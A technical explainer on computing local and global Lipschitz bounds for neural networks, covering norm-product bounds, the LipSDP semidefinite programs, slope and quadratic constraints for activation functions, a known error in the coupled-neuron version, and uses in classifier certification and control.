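# Local Lipschitz bounds for neural networks by semidefinite and convex programming, and their looseness for nonlinear dynamics

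## What a local Lipschitz constant is and what it is used for

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $L$ such that the distance between any two outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their inputs. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If $L = 5$, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5, even for untested inputs. Engineers therefore want the constant for networks that classify images, control machines or replace the equations of a physical system. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice limits exact answers to small networks, so much of the research is on upper bounds that can be computed by convex optimisation. Such a bound may be close to the true constant for a network and still be far too large when that network is part of a feedback loop or a differential equation.

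### Global and local constants

A feedforward network alternates between linear maps and a fixed nonlinear function. Starting from the input $x^0 = x$, each hidden layer computes

$$x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, \ell - 1,$$

and the output is $f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell$. The $W^k$ are weight matrices and the $b^k$ bias vectors. The map $\phi$ applies an activation function to each entry separately, for example $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ or $\tanh$. The number that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation.

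On a region $X$ of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is

$$L(f, X) = \sup_{x \neq y \,\in\, X} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

If $X$ is the whole input space, this is the global constant. If $X$ is a smaller set, typically a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around one data point, it is a local constant. The local constant cannot exceed the global one, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs of points.

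Two very small networks make the difference visible:

$$f_a(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 1), \qquad f_b(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

Each network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first, $f_a$, is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. The second simplifies to the identity, $f_b(x) = x$. Both have global Lipschitz constant 1, but between $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ the local constant is 0 for $f_a$ and 1 for $f_b$.

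### The largest Jacobian

The definition compares all pairs of points, but on a convex region (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) it is enough to consider the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives, at each single point. The local constant equals the largest norm of $J(x)$ over the region, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

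The argument has two halves. At any point $z$ inside the region, take a tiny step in the direction that $J(z)$ stretches most. The ratio of output change to input change then approaches $\|J(z)\|$, so $L$ is at least that large. In the other direction, walk from $x$ to $y$ along the segment between them:

$$f(y) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(y - x)\big)(y - x)\, dt.$$

The right-hand side is an average of Jacobians applied to $y - x$, and the norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the terms averaged. So $L$ is at most the largest $\|J\|$ on the segment from $x$ to $y$.

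This works only if the segment stays inside the region. Suppose the region consists of two separate intervals, from $-1$ to 0 and from 1 to 2. The slope of $f_a$ is zero at every point of both intervals, but its output differs by 1 between the points 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant on this region is 1.

ReLU networks have kinks where no Jacobian exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, handled these with Clarke's generalised Jacobian. At a point $x$, this is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of points that approach $x$ and where the network is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For relu at 0, the set is every number between 0 and 1. For $f_b$ at 0, it contains only the number 1, as it should. They proved that the local constant equals the largest norm in these sets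 over the region, for any choice of norms on inputs and outputs. They state the theorem for any open region, but their proof also uses the segment from $x$ to $y$, so it too needs the region to be convex.

The kinks do not raise the maximum, since the norm of a weighted average of matrices never exceeds the largest of their norms. However, software can still return the wrong derivative at a kink. PyTorch sets the slope of relu at 0 to 0, and Jordan and Dimakis give a way of writing the identity with two ReLUs for which automatic differentiation then returns 2 at the origin. For $f_b$ the same convention returns 0. Both answers are wrong, but such cases are rare. Jordan and Dimakis also showed that, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, the chain rule yields exactly the generalised Jacobian if the slope of relu at 0 is allowed to take every value from 0 to 1.

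### The choice of norm

A Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distance, usually the Euclidean norm $\ell_2$, the largest absolute entry $\ell_\infty$, or the sum of absolute entries $\ell_1$. For a network with a single output, the constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other.

The choice of input norm has a large effect on the Lipschitz constant in high dimension. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image has a gradient of 784 ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 28 for input changes measured in $\ell_2$, 784 in $\ell_\infty$, and 1 in $\ell_1$.

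Converting a Lipschitz bound from one norm to another can loosen it. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) note in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that a Euclidean bound becomes a bound for $\ell_\infty$ input changes when multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the input dimension. For the sum of the pixels in a 784-pixel image, this turns the Euclidean constant of 28 into $28 \times 28 = 784$, which is the exact $\ell_\infty$ constant. For a function that returns a single pixel, the true constant is 1 in all three norms, but the conversion gives 28. The conversion can therefore make a method that works in one norm look poor in a comparison that uses another, even if its relaxation is tight. The norm below is Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

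### Certifying a classifier

The main use of these constants is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Suppose a network has one output per class and picks the class $c$ with the largest output. Its margin at $x$ is the lead over the runner-up,

$$m(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin $m$, a perturbation of length $r$ can reduce $m(x)$ by at most $Lr$, so the label stays the same for every perturbation shorter than $m(x)/L$.

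Often $L$ is instead a Lipschitz constant for the whole output vector $f$. The difference $f_c - f_j$ is the inner product of $f$ with a vector of Euclidean length $\sqrt{2}$, whose only nonzero entries are $+1$ and $-1$. The difference can therefore change at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as $f$, and the safe radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. If $L$ is only known to bound each output separately, one output could fall while the other rises, and the radius drops to $m(x)/(2L)$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general formula for $p$-norms on both inputs and outputs, with the factor $2^{1 - 1/p}$ in the denominator. Published radii are comparable only if they use the same convention.

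A local Lipschitz bound holds only inside the region for which it was computed, which also limits the certified radius. If the margin is 3, a global bound of 10 gives a certified radius of $3/(10\sqrt{2})$, about 0.21. A local bound of 4, valid on a ball of radius 0.5, gives $3/(4\sqrt{2})$, about 0.53, but the certified radius is only 0.5 because the bound is not valid beyond that. The local constant might be higher on a larger ball.

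*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses the same inequality during training. It adds $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon L$, the most that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ could reduce the margin, to the output of every wrong class and trains the network to classify correctly despite this addition.

### Control and reachability

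The second use concerns networks that act repeatedly. Fazlyab and colleagues point to feedback loops in which a network is the controller. The network's Lipschitz constant bounds its gain, and a bound on the gain can prove the loop stable. For example, let the state follow $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + u(x_k)$, where $u$ is a network with Lipschitz constant $L$. Two runs at distance $d$ are at most $(0.5 + L)\,d$ apart after one step. If $L = 0.4$, the factor is 0.9, so all runs approach each other. An engineer who has only the valid but loose bound 0.8 gets a factor of 1.3, which doesn't prove stability even though the loop is stable.

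Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. If one time step has Lipschitz constant $L$, then after $k$ steps a ball of radius $r$ around a starting state lies within $L^k r$ of the trajectory from its centre. Overestimating $L$ by a factor $c$ therefore loosens this bound by a factor $c^k$. A local bound on $L$ is useful here only as long as the trajectories provably stay in the region where it holds.

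### The norm-product bound

The simplest upper bound takes the layers one at a time. Feed two inputs $x$ and $y$ through the first layer. The bias cancels in the difference, and the matrix stretches what is left by at most its spectral norm $\|W^0\|$, its largest singular value. If the activation function has slopes between 0 and 1, it multiplies each entry of the difference by some number between 0 and 1, which cannot make the difference longer. The next layer repeats this with $W^1$, and so on to the output:

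$$L(f) \le \|W^\ell\| \cdot \|W^{\ell-1}\| \cdots \|W^0\|.$$

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid satisfy the condition on the slopes, but GELU does not. Luo and colleagues put its Lipschitz constant at about 1.13, so for a GELU network one has to include that factor once per hidden layer.

For $f_a$, the first weight matrix is the column $(1, 1)$ and the second is the row $(1, -1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. For $f_b$, the column is $(1, -1)$ and the row is the same, so the bound is also 2.

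The product of norms is too large by a factor of 2 for both networks, but for different reasons. In $f_a$, it ignores the directions of the layers. The first layer sends a change of input in the direction $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1, -1)$, the direction the last layer responds to most strongly. In $f_b$, the layers line up perfectly, but the product ignores which neurons can be active together. The slope would be 2 if both neurons were active at once, but one is active only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$.

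In deeper networks the losses multiply. Jordan and Dimakis compared the product with exact values on small ReLU networks with three hidden layers. The product was 213% too high on networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and 997% too high on networks trained on synthetic data. Part of that excess comes from a factor $\sqrt{n}$ needed to convert from the Euclidean norm.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and exact values

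Papers on Lipschitz estimation report lower bounds, upper bounds or exact values. A lower bound is the easiest to get, by computing the Jacobian at many points of the region and taking the largest norm. An upper bound comes with a proof that the true constant is no larger. An exact value is both a lower and an upper bound. The looseness of an upper bound is its ratio to the true constant, so the norm-product bound has looseness 2 on both $f_a$ and $f_b$. When the true constant can't be computed, dividing the upper bound by a sampled lower bound gives an upper bound on the looseness.

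Certifying safety requires an upper bound on $L$. The certified radius has $L$ in the denominator, so an underestimate makes the radius too large, and the certified ball may then contain an input that the network gets wrong. An overestimate makes the radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still valid.

Sampling can badly underestimate the local Lipschitz constant. On the interval from $-10$ to 10, $f_a$ has slope 1 on one twentieth of the interval and slope 0 on the rest. Ten uniformly random samples all land on the flat parts with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. The estimate is then $L = 0$, which would certify an infinite radius. Replacing random points with gradient ascent helps in practice, but Huang and colleagues point out that the result is still not a sound bound, so it cannot be used for certification.

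CLEVER, from 2018, was an early attempt to improve on plain random sampling. As Luo and colleagues describe it, CLEVER fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest sampled gradient norms and takes the distribution's upper end point as the estimate. In tests by Jordan and Dimakis, plain random sampling was 42% too low on the digit networks and 33% too low on the synthetic ones. CLEVER was 37% too low on the digit networks but 28% too high on the synthetic ones, so its estimate can't be used as either an upper or a lower bound.

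### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

The better upper bounds rest on a kind of optimisation problem that generalises linear programming. A symmetric matrix $M$ defines a quadratic function $v^\top M v$ of a vector $v$. The matrix is positive semidefinite, in symbols $M \succeq 0$, if this function is never negative, which is the same as saying that $M$ has no negative eigenvalue. For a 2-by-2 matrix one can check this by hand:

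$$\begin{bmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a \ge 0,\; c \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; ac \ge b^2.$$

A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, is the condition $M \succeq 0$ (or $M \preceq 0$, no positive eigenvalue) for a matrix whose entries depend linearly on some unknowns, with constants allowed. Take unknowns $s$ and $t$ and require

$$\begin{bmatrix} s & 1 \\ 1 & t \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

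This holds when $s$ and $t$ are positive and $st \ge 1$, which is the region on and above one branch of a hyperbola. The boundary is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities can describe the region. The region is still convex because, for each fixed $v$, the condition $v^\top M v \ge 0$ is a linear inequality in $s$ and $t$, and the LMI imposes all of these inequalities together.

A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Minimising $s + t$ in the example gives $s = t = 1$ and the value 2. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false local minimum. If the objective is an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant, every point that satisfies the LMI gives a valid bound, even if the solver stops before reaching the best one, which is useful for certification.

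The last tool is the Schur complement, which trades a quadratic condition for a linear one on a larger matrix. If $C$ has only positive eigenvalues, then

$$\begin{bmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad A - B\,C^{-1}B^\top \succeq 0.$$

To see why, write the quadratic function of the large matrix for a vector with parts $u$ and $v$, and complete the square in $v$. With $w = v + C^{-1}B^\top u$ it becomes

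$$w^\top C\, w + u^\top \big(A - B\,C^{-1}B^\top\big)\, u.$$

The first term is never negative, and the choice $v = -C^{-1}B^\top u$ makes it zero. What remains is the condition on the right.

This already gives the Lipschitz constant of a linear map as an SDP. The map $x \mapsto Wx$ has constant at most $\sqrt{\rho}$ when $\rho I - W^\top W \succeq 0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. By the Schur complement that is the same as

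$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & W^\top \\ W & I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which is linear in $\rho$ and also in $W$, so $W$ could itself be an unknown. For the first layer of $f_a$, the column $(1, 1)$, the condition is $\rho \ge 2$, and the smallest bound is $\sqrt{2}$, the norm found above. LipSDP, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues for whole networks, likewise minimises $\rho$ subject to an LMI and returns $\sqrt{\rho}$, with extra unknowns to account for the activation functions.

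## Bounding a network through the slopes of its activation functions

The norm-product bound uses only one property of an activation function, that it never increases the distance between two inputs. ReLU and tanh also never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show how this second property tightens the bound for the function $\phi(\mu x) - \phi(\lambda x)$, where $\mu > \lambda > 0$. If the slopes of $\phi$ may lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, the best possible bound is $\mu + \lambda$. If they lie between 0 and 1, the bound drops to $\mu$, because the two terms can no longer change in the same direction. LipSDP applies the same reasoning to whole networks.

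### From slopes to a quadratic inequality

An activation function $\phi$ has slope bounds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if every difference quotient lies between them:

$$\alpha \le \frac{\phi(u) - \phi(v)}{u - v} \le \beta \qquad \text{for all } u \neq v.$$

Write $\Delta z = u - v$ for the change in the pre-activation and $\Delta a = \phi(u) - \phi(v)$ for the change in the neuron's output. The condition says that $\Delta a$ lies between $\alpha\,\Delta z$ and $\beta\,\Delta z$, which is the same as

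$$(\Delta a - \alpha\,\Delta z)(\beta\,\Delta z - \Delta a) \ge 0.$$

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, a quadratic inequality that the input and output differences of a function satisfy. For a single neuron, it is equivalent to the slope bounds. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, it becomes $\Delta a\,(\Delta z - \Delta a) \ge 0$.

Control engineers used such constraints long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) traces them to Zames in the 1960s and to Yakubovich, Megretski and Rantzer in the 1990s, who replaced a nonlinear or unknown component of a system with inequalities relating its inputs and outputs.

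### The matrix inequality for one hidden layer

Take a network $f(x) = W^1\phi(W^0x + b^0) + b^1$ with slopes between 0 and 1, and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The bias cancels in the difference, so the pre-activations differ by $W^0\Delta x$. The hidden neurons' outputs differ by some vector $\Delta a$, and the network's outputs by $W^1\Delta a$. The goal is a number $\rho$ with

$$\|W^1\Delta a\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2,$$

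because $\sqrt\rho$ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Each neuron $i$ supplies one inequality, $\Delta a_i(\Delta z_i - \Delta a_i) \ge 0$. Multiply it by $2\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the neuron's multiplier, and add over all neurons. If $T$ is the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal, the sum reads

$$2\,\Delta a^\top T\,(W^0\Delta x - \Delta a) \ge 0.$$

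Now suppose that $\rho$ and $T$ satisfy

$$\|W^1\Delta a\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\,\Delta a^\top T\,(W^0\Delta x - \Delta a) \le 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$, including pairs that the network can never produce. For pairs that it does produce, the term with $T$ is at least 0, so the other two terms sum to at most 0. That is the inequality the proof needs.

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta a$ together, so the condition is an LMI:

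$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top} T \\ T W^0 & -2T + W^{1\top}W^1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

For general slope bounds, write $m = (\alpha+\beta)/2$ for the middle slope and $p = \alpha\beta$ for the product of the two bounds. The same steps then give the version of Fazlyab and colleagues:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I - 2p\,W^{0\top}TW^0 & 2m\,W^{0\top}T \\ 2m\,TW^0 & W^{1\top}W^1 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

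The weights are known, so the matrix is linear in $\rho$ and the multipliers $\lambda_i$. LipSDP minimises $\rho$ subject to this LMI and $\lambda_i \ge 0$.

### Two networks by hand

Both toy networks from the previous section are small enough to solve by hand. We give both neurons the same multiplier $t$ and define $s = \Delta a_1 + \Delta a_2$ and $d = \Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2$. The output weights are $(1, -1)$ in both networks, so the output difference is $d$.

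In $f_a(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, both pre-activations change by $\Delta x$. The quadratic function becomes

$$d^2 - \rho\,\Delta x^2 + 2t\,s\,\Delta x - t\,(s^2 + d^2) = -(t-1)\,d^2 - t\,(s - \Delta x)^2 + (t - \rho)\,\Delta x^2.$$

It is never positive if $t \ge 1$ and $\rho \ge t$. The smallest choice is $t = \rho = 1$, so the bound is 1, which is the true constant.

In $f_b(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, the pre-activations change by $\Delta x$ and $-\Delta x$. The function is now

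$$-t\,s^2 - (t-1)\left(d - \frac{t}{t-1}\Delta x\right)^2 + \left(\frac{t^2}{t-1} - \rho\right)\Delta x^2,$$

which requires $t > 1$ and $\rho \ge t^2/(t-1)$. At $t = 1.5$ and at $t = 3$ the right-hand side is 4.5. Its minimum is 4, at $t = 2$, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1, and LipSDP does no better than the norm-product bound.

Separate multipliers for the two neurons would not tighten the bound. The pair $\Delta a_1 = \Delta x$, $\Delta a_2 = -\Delta x$ gives each neuron slope 1, so it satisfies both slope constraints, and its output difference is $2\Delta x$. The real network never produces this pair because its two neurons are never active together. The constraints allow it because they restrict each neuron's slope separately, without restricting which slopes can occur together.

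For networks with one input, one hidden layer, one output and slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP's optimum can be computed from the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. It is the larger of the sum of the positive products and the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. The products are 1 and $-1$ for $f_a$, which gives a bound of 1, and 1 and 1 for $f_b$, which gives a bound of 2. LipSDP therefore accounts for cancellation between neurons whose products have opposite signs, which the norm-product bound misses.

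### What the bound leaves out

The biases cancel in the first step of the derivation and do not reappear, so a LipSDP bound holds for every network with the same weights, whatever its biases. Changing both biases of $f_b$ to 1 gives $\mathrm{relu}(x+1) - \mathrm{relu}(1-x)$, which has slope 2 between $-1$ and 1 because both neurons are active there. Any valid bound for $f_b$ computed from only the weights and the activation function must therefore be at least 2, whatever constraints it uses.

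The bound can also be infinitely loose. With both biases set to 0, the weights of $f_a$ give $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, which is zero everywhere, but LipSDP still returns 1. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that, for both ReLU and tanh, there are networks with one input, one output and $d$ hidden neurons whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from 0 to a multiple of $d$ when only the biases change. They conclude that semidefinite bounds can lose a factor proportional to the width in each layer, and so can become exponentially loose in deep networks. These are constructed worst cases, and trained networks may be far from them. Slope ranges computed for a particular region of inputs depend on the biases, which is one reason local bounds can be tighter.

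Adding up the constraints causes a smaller loss. The matrix inequality uses only their weighted sum, which can allow more than the separate constraints do when there are several inputs. Take a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons without biases, whose incoming weights are three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees, and let the output be the sum of the three neurons' outputs. The gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. Each vector has length 1, as does the sum of any two, and all three sum to zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 if the slopes could be chosen freely between 0 and 1. By symmetry the best multipliers are equal, and the program gives $\rho = 1.125$, so the bound is $\sqrt{\rho} \approx 1.06$. The norm-product bound is 2.12.

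### Deeper networks

For more hidden layers, the derivation repeats itself. Each layer's neurons supply slope constraints with their own multipliers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. With two hidden layers, slopes between 0 and 1, and multiplier matrices $T_1$ and $T_2$, the condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top}T_1 & 0 \\ T_1W^0 & -2T_1 & W^{1\top}T_2 \\ 0 & T_2W^1 & -2T_2 + W^{2\top}W^2 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

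The zeros in the corners are there because the second hidden layer receives the input only through the first. Later solvers exploit this pattern.

For any number $\ell$ of hidden layers, stack the input difference and the output differences of all hidden layers into one vector $\xi$. Let $A\xi$ be the vector of all pre-activation differences and $B\xi$ the vector of all activation differences. Let $E\xi = \Delta x$ pick out the input difference and $C\xi$ be the difference of the network's outputs. Then the LMI is

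$$C^\top C - \rho\,E^\top E + (B - \alpha A)^\top T\,(\beta A - B) + (\beta A - B)^\top T\,(B - \alpha A) \preceq 0.$$

The slope-based bound improves on the norm-product bound because it treats all layers in a single inequality. Splitting a deep network into pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the results takes less computation, but ignores how the pieces interact.

### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

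Fazlyab and colleagues proposed several versions of LipSDP that balance accuracy against computation. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for every hidden neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all neurons in a layer, so a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has 5 multipliers instead of 500. Both give valid bounds, but LipSDP-Layer's is never tighter because it solves the same problem with fewer free variables.

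Rescaling a neuron can make LipSDP-Layer much looser than LipSDP-Neuron. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to the first neuron of $f_a$ gives incoming weights $(10, 1)$ and outgoing weights $(0.1, -1)$. The norm-product bound rises from 2 to 10.1, and LipSDP-Layer gives half of that, 5.05. LipSDP-Neuron still gives 1, because its multipliers, 0.01 and 1, undo the rescaling.

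This suggests tightening the norm-product bound by first rescaling the neurons to make the product as small as possible, which takes little computation. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with three layers of width 100 that classifies handwritten digits, and optimal rescaling lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94. ECLipsE, which solves the semidefinite problem layer by layer, reached 17.88 but took about nine times as long. Rescaling alone therefore achieved a little over half of the reduction from semidefinite programming. This result is for one network, but they also report that the remaining gap nearly vanishes in some other settings, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser.

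### The version that was wrong

The most accurate version in the original work, LipSDP-Network, also coupled pairs of neurons. Besides the constraint for each neuron, it used for every pair $i, j$ the inequality

$$(\Delta a_i - \Delta a_j)\big[(\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) - (\Delta a_i - \Delta a_j)\big] \ge 0,$$

here for slopes between 0 and 1. In matrix terms, $T$ could have entries off the diagonal. This inequality is false in general, and the program that uses it can return numbers below the true constant.

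Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found the error. Their counterexample to the inequality has two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations move from $(-1.5, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The first neuron's output stays at 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1. So $\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 = 0.5$ and $\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2 = -1$, and the left-hand side is $-1 \times 1.5 = -1.5$. (They include the factor 2 and print $-2$ where the correct value is $-3$, but the sign is all that matters.)

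They also give a network with two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled program certifies an arbitrarily small constant for it. The certified constant is also too small for $f_a$. Both of its pre-activations change by $\Delta x$, so the coupled inequality reduces to $-(\Delta a_1 - \Delta a_2)^2 \ge 0$, which would force the two neurons' outputs to change by equal amounts. The program would therefore certify a constant of 0, even though between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ one neuron's output rises by 1, the other's stays the same, and $f_a$ rises from 0 to 1.

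The mistake is understandable because the slope condition does apply to $z_i - z_j$ and $a_i - a_j$ when neurons $i$ and $j$ have the same activation function and the network receives a single input. Their pre-activations and outputs are then two points on one curve. But a Lipschitz bound compares two inputs. Between those inputs, each neuron moves along the curve from its own starting point, and the slope there can be anything between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, independently of the other neuron's.

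The theorem is correct when $T$ is diagonal, and later work uses it in that form. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restates it with diagonal multipliers for this reason. Some secondary accounts still repeat the error. The review by Luo and colleagues, for example, takes its multiplier set from the 2019 lemma. Anyone who implements LipSDP from such a description should restrict $T$ to diagonal matrices.

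Some constraints that couple neurons are valid. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterised all incremental quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. Their description uses copositive matrices, meaning matrices $M$ with $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$ without negative entries. Checking copositivity is hard, so they replace it with a stronger condition that a semidefinite program can handle. On a small example, the larger set of constraints lowered the Lipschitz bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817, about 6%. They call their examples academic, and the constraints still leave out the biases, so the bound for $f_b$ would stay at 2.

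### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on random networks and on classifiers for handwritten digits, using a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory. They compared LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron, with LipSDP-Layer, which uses one per layer. For a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3 seconds. For 3,000 neurons, they took 735 and 473 seconds. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the researchers split the network into five-layer pieces, and the two versions took 708 and 216 seconds.

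On digit classifiers with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy, LipSDP-Neuron gave lower values than CPLip and SeqLip, the two earlier methods that could handle such networks. CPLip requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of layers. SeqLip uses a greedy search and can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant. LipSDP-Neuron's advantage over the norm-product bound grew with depth. Kuang and colleagues put the looseness of the norm product in these experiments at more than $10^{20}$ for a random network of 100 layers.

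Fazlyab and colleagues also concluded that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had no exact values and instead compared their bounds with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, $\|W^\ell \cdots W^0\|$, which they treated as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This is the norm of the Jacobian when every neuron has slope 1, but a ReLU network may have no input where that happens, so the norm can exceed the true constant. For $f_b$ it is 2, twice the true constant. When the slope range includes 1, LipSDP cannot go below this norm because its constraints allow every neuron to have slope 1. The agreement therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest value its constraints allow, but the true constants could be lower.

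They also ran LipSDP-Network on a single layer of 100 neurons, coupling more and more pairs of them. Those runs used the invalid multipliers, so the resulting values are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

### Which activation functions are covered

The derivation works for any activation function with finite slope bounds. The table lists the tightest slope bounds for common activation functions $\phi$. It also covers the function $\phi(x) - \phi(-x)$, which results from using each $\phi$ with the weights of $f_b$.

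| Activation function | Slope bounds | LipSDP bound for $\phi(x) - \phi(-x)$ | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| leaky ReLU (slope 0.1 below zero) | 0.1 to 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| tanh | 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ELU (parameter 1) | 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SiLU | −0.10 to 1.10 | 2.20 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.13 to 1.13 | 2.26 | 1 |

The bound is exact for tanh, the sigmoid and ELU because both neurons are steepest at the same input, $x = 0$. For ReLU, SiLU and GELU, the function is again the identity, and the bound is more than double the true value for the two smooth activations, SiLU and GELU.

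Slope bounds that are wider than necessary keep the Lipschitz bound valid but make it less accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with slopes from 0 to 1, but its steepest slope is only 1/4, as Pauli and colleagues note. The wider range makes the LipSDP bound four times larger for each hidden layer, or 64 times larger for three layers.

The lower slope bound $\alpha$ also affects how tight the computed bound is. If leaky ReLUs replace the ReLUs in $f_a$ and the weights stay the same, the exact bound is 0.9, but a program that sets $\alpha = 0$ gives 1. Pauli and colleagues accept the looser bound because they use the LMI during training, when the weights are unknowns, and the condition is not convex in the weights if $\alpha > 0$.

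SiLU and GELU dip below zero for moderately negative inputs, so their slopes are negative in places. They therefore violate the original definition's requirement that $\alpha \ge 0$, although Fazlyab and colleagues wrote that all activation functions used in deep learning meet it. The derivation never uses the sign of $\alpha$, so the requirement can be dropped when bounding a given network. For training, ul Abdeen and colleagues split each activation function into a linear part with the middle slope $(\alpha+\beta)/2$ and a remainder, and rescale the remainder to have slopes between $-1$ and 1. This allows negative slopes and gives a condition that is convex in the transformed weights and multipliers.

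*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives each neuron its own slope bounds, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, so a network can mix activation functions. This also makes it possible to use different slope ranges on a region of inputs.

### Layers that act on several neurons at once

Some activation functions act on several entries at once. GroupSort divides the pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, since it returns the larger and smaller of two numbers. These functions are popular in networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) cites results that ReLU networks with constrained layers cannot approximate some functions and that their gradients shrink as the networks get deeper. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves the length of the gradient.

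One can write MaxMin with ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, applied slope constraints to this form and got a squared bound of 2. The true constant is 1, because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors. The bound is loose because, as in $f_b$, the two ReLUs receive opposite pre-activations but the constraints allow both to have slope 1. Both sorted outputs would then equal $x_1$, so a change in $x_1$ would count twice.

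Their remedy is to describe the sorting of a whole group by two facts. Sorting does not increase distances, and it leaves the sum of the entries unchanged. For a group with input difference $\Delta z$ and output difference $\Delta a$, this gives

$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta z\|^2 - \|\Delta a\|^2\big) + \gamma\big((\mathbf 1^\top\Delta z)^2 - (\mathbf 1^\top\Delta a)^2\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The first bracket is never negative, so $\lambda$ must be at least 0. The second is always zero, so $\gamma$ can have either sign. Their full constraint has two more families of multipliers, which they set to zero in practice because tests gave the same bounds without them.

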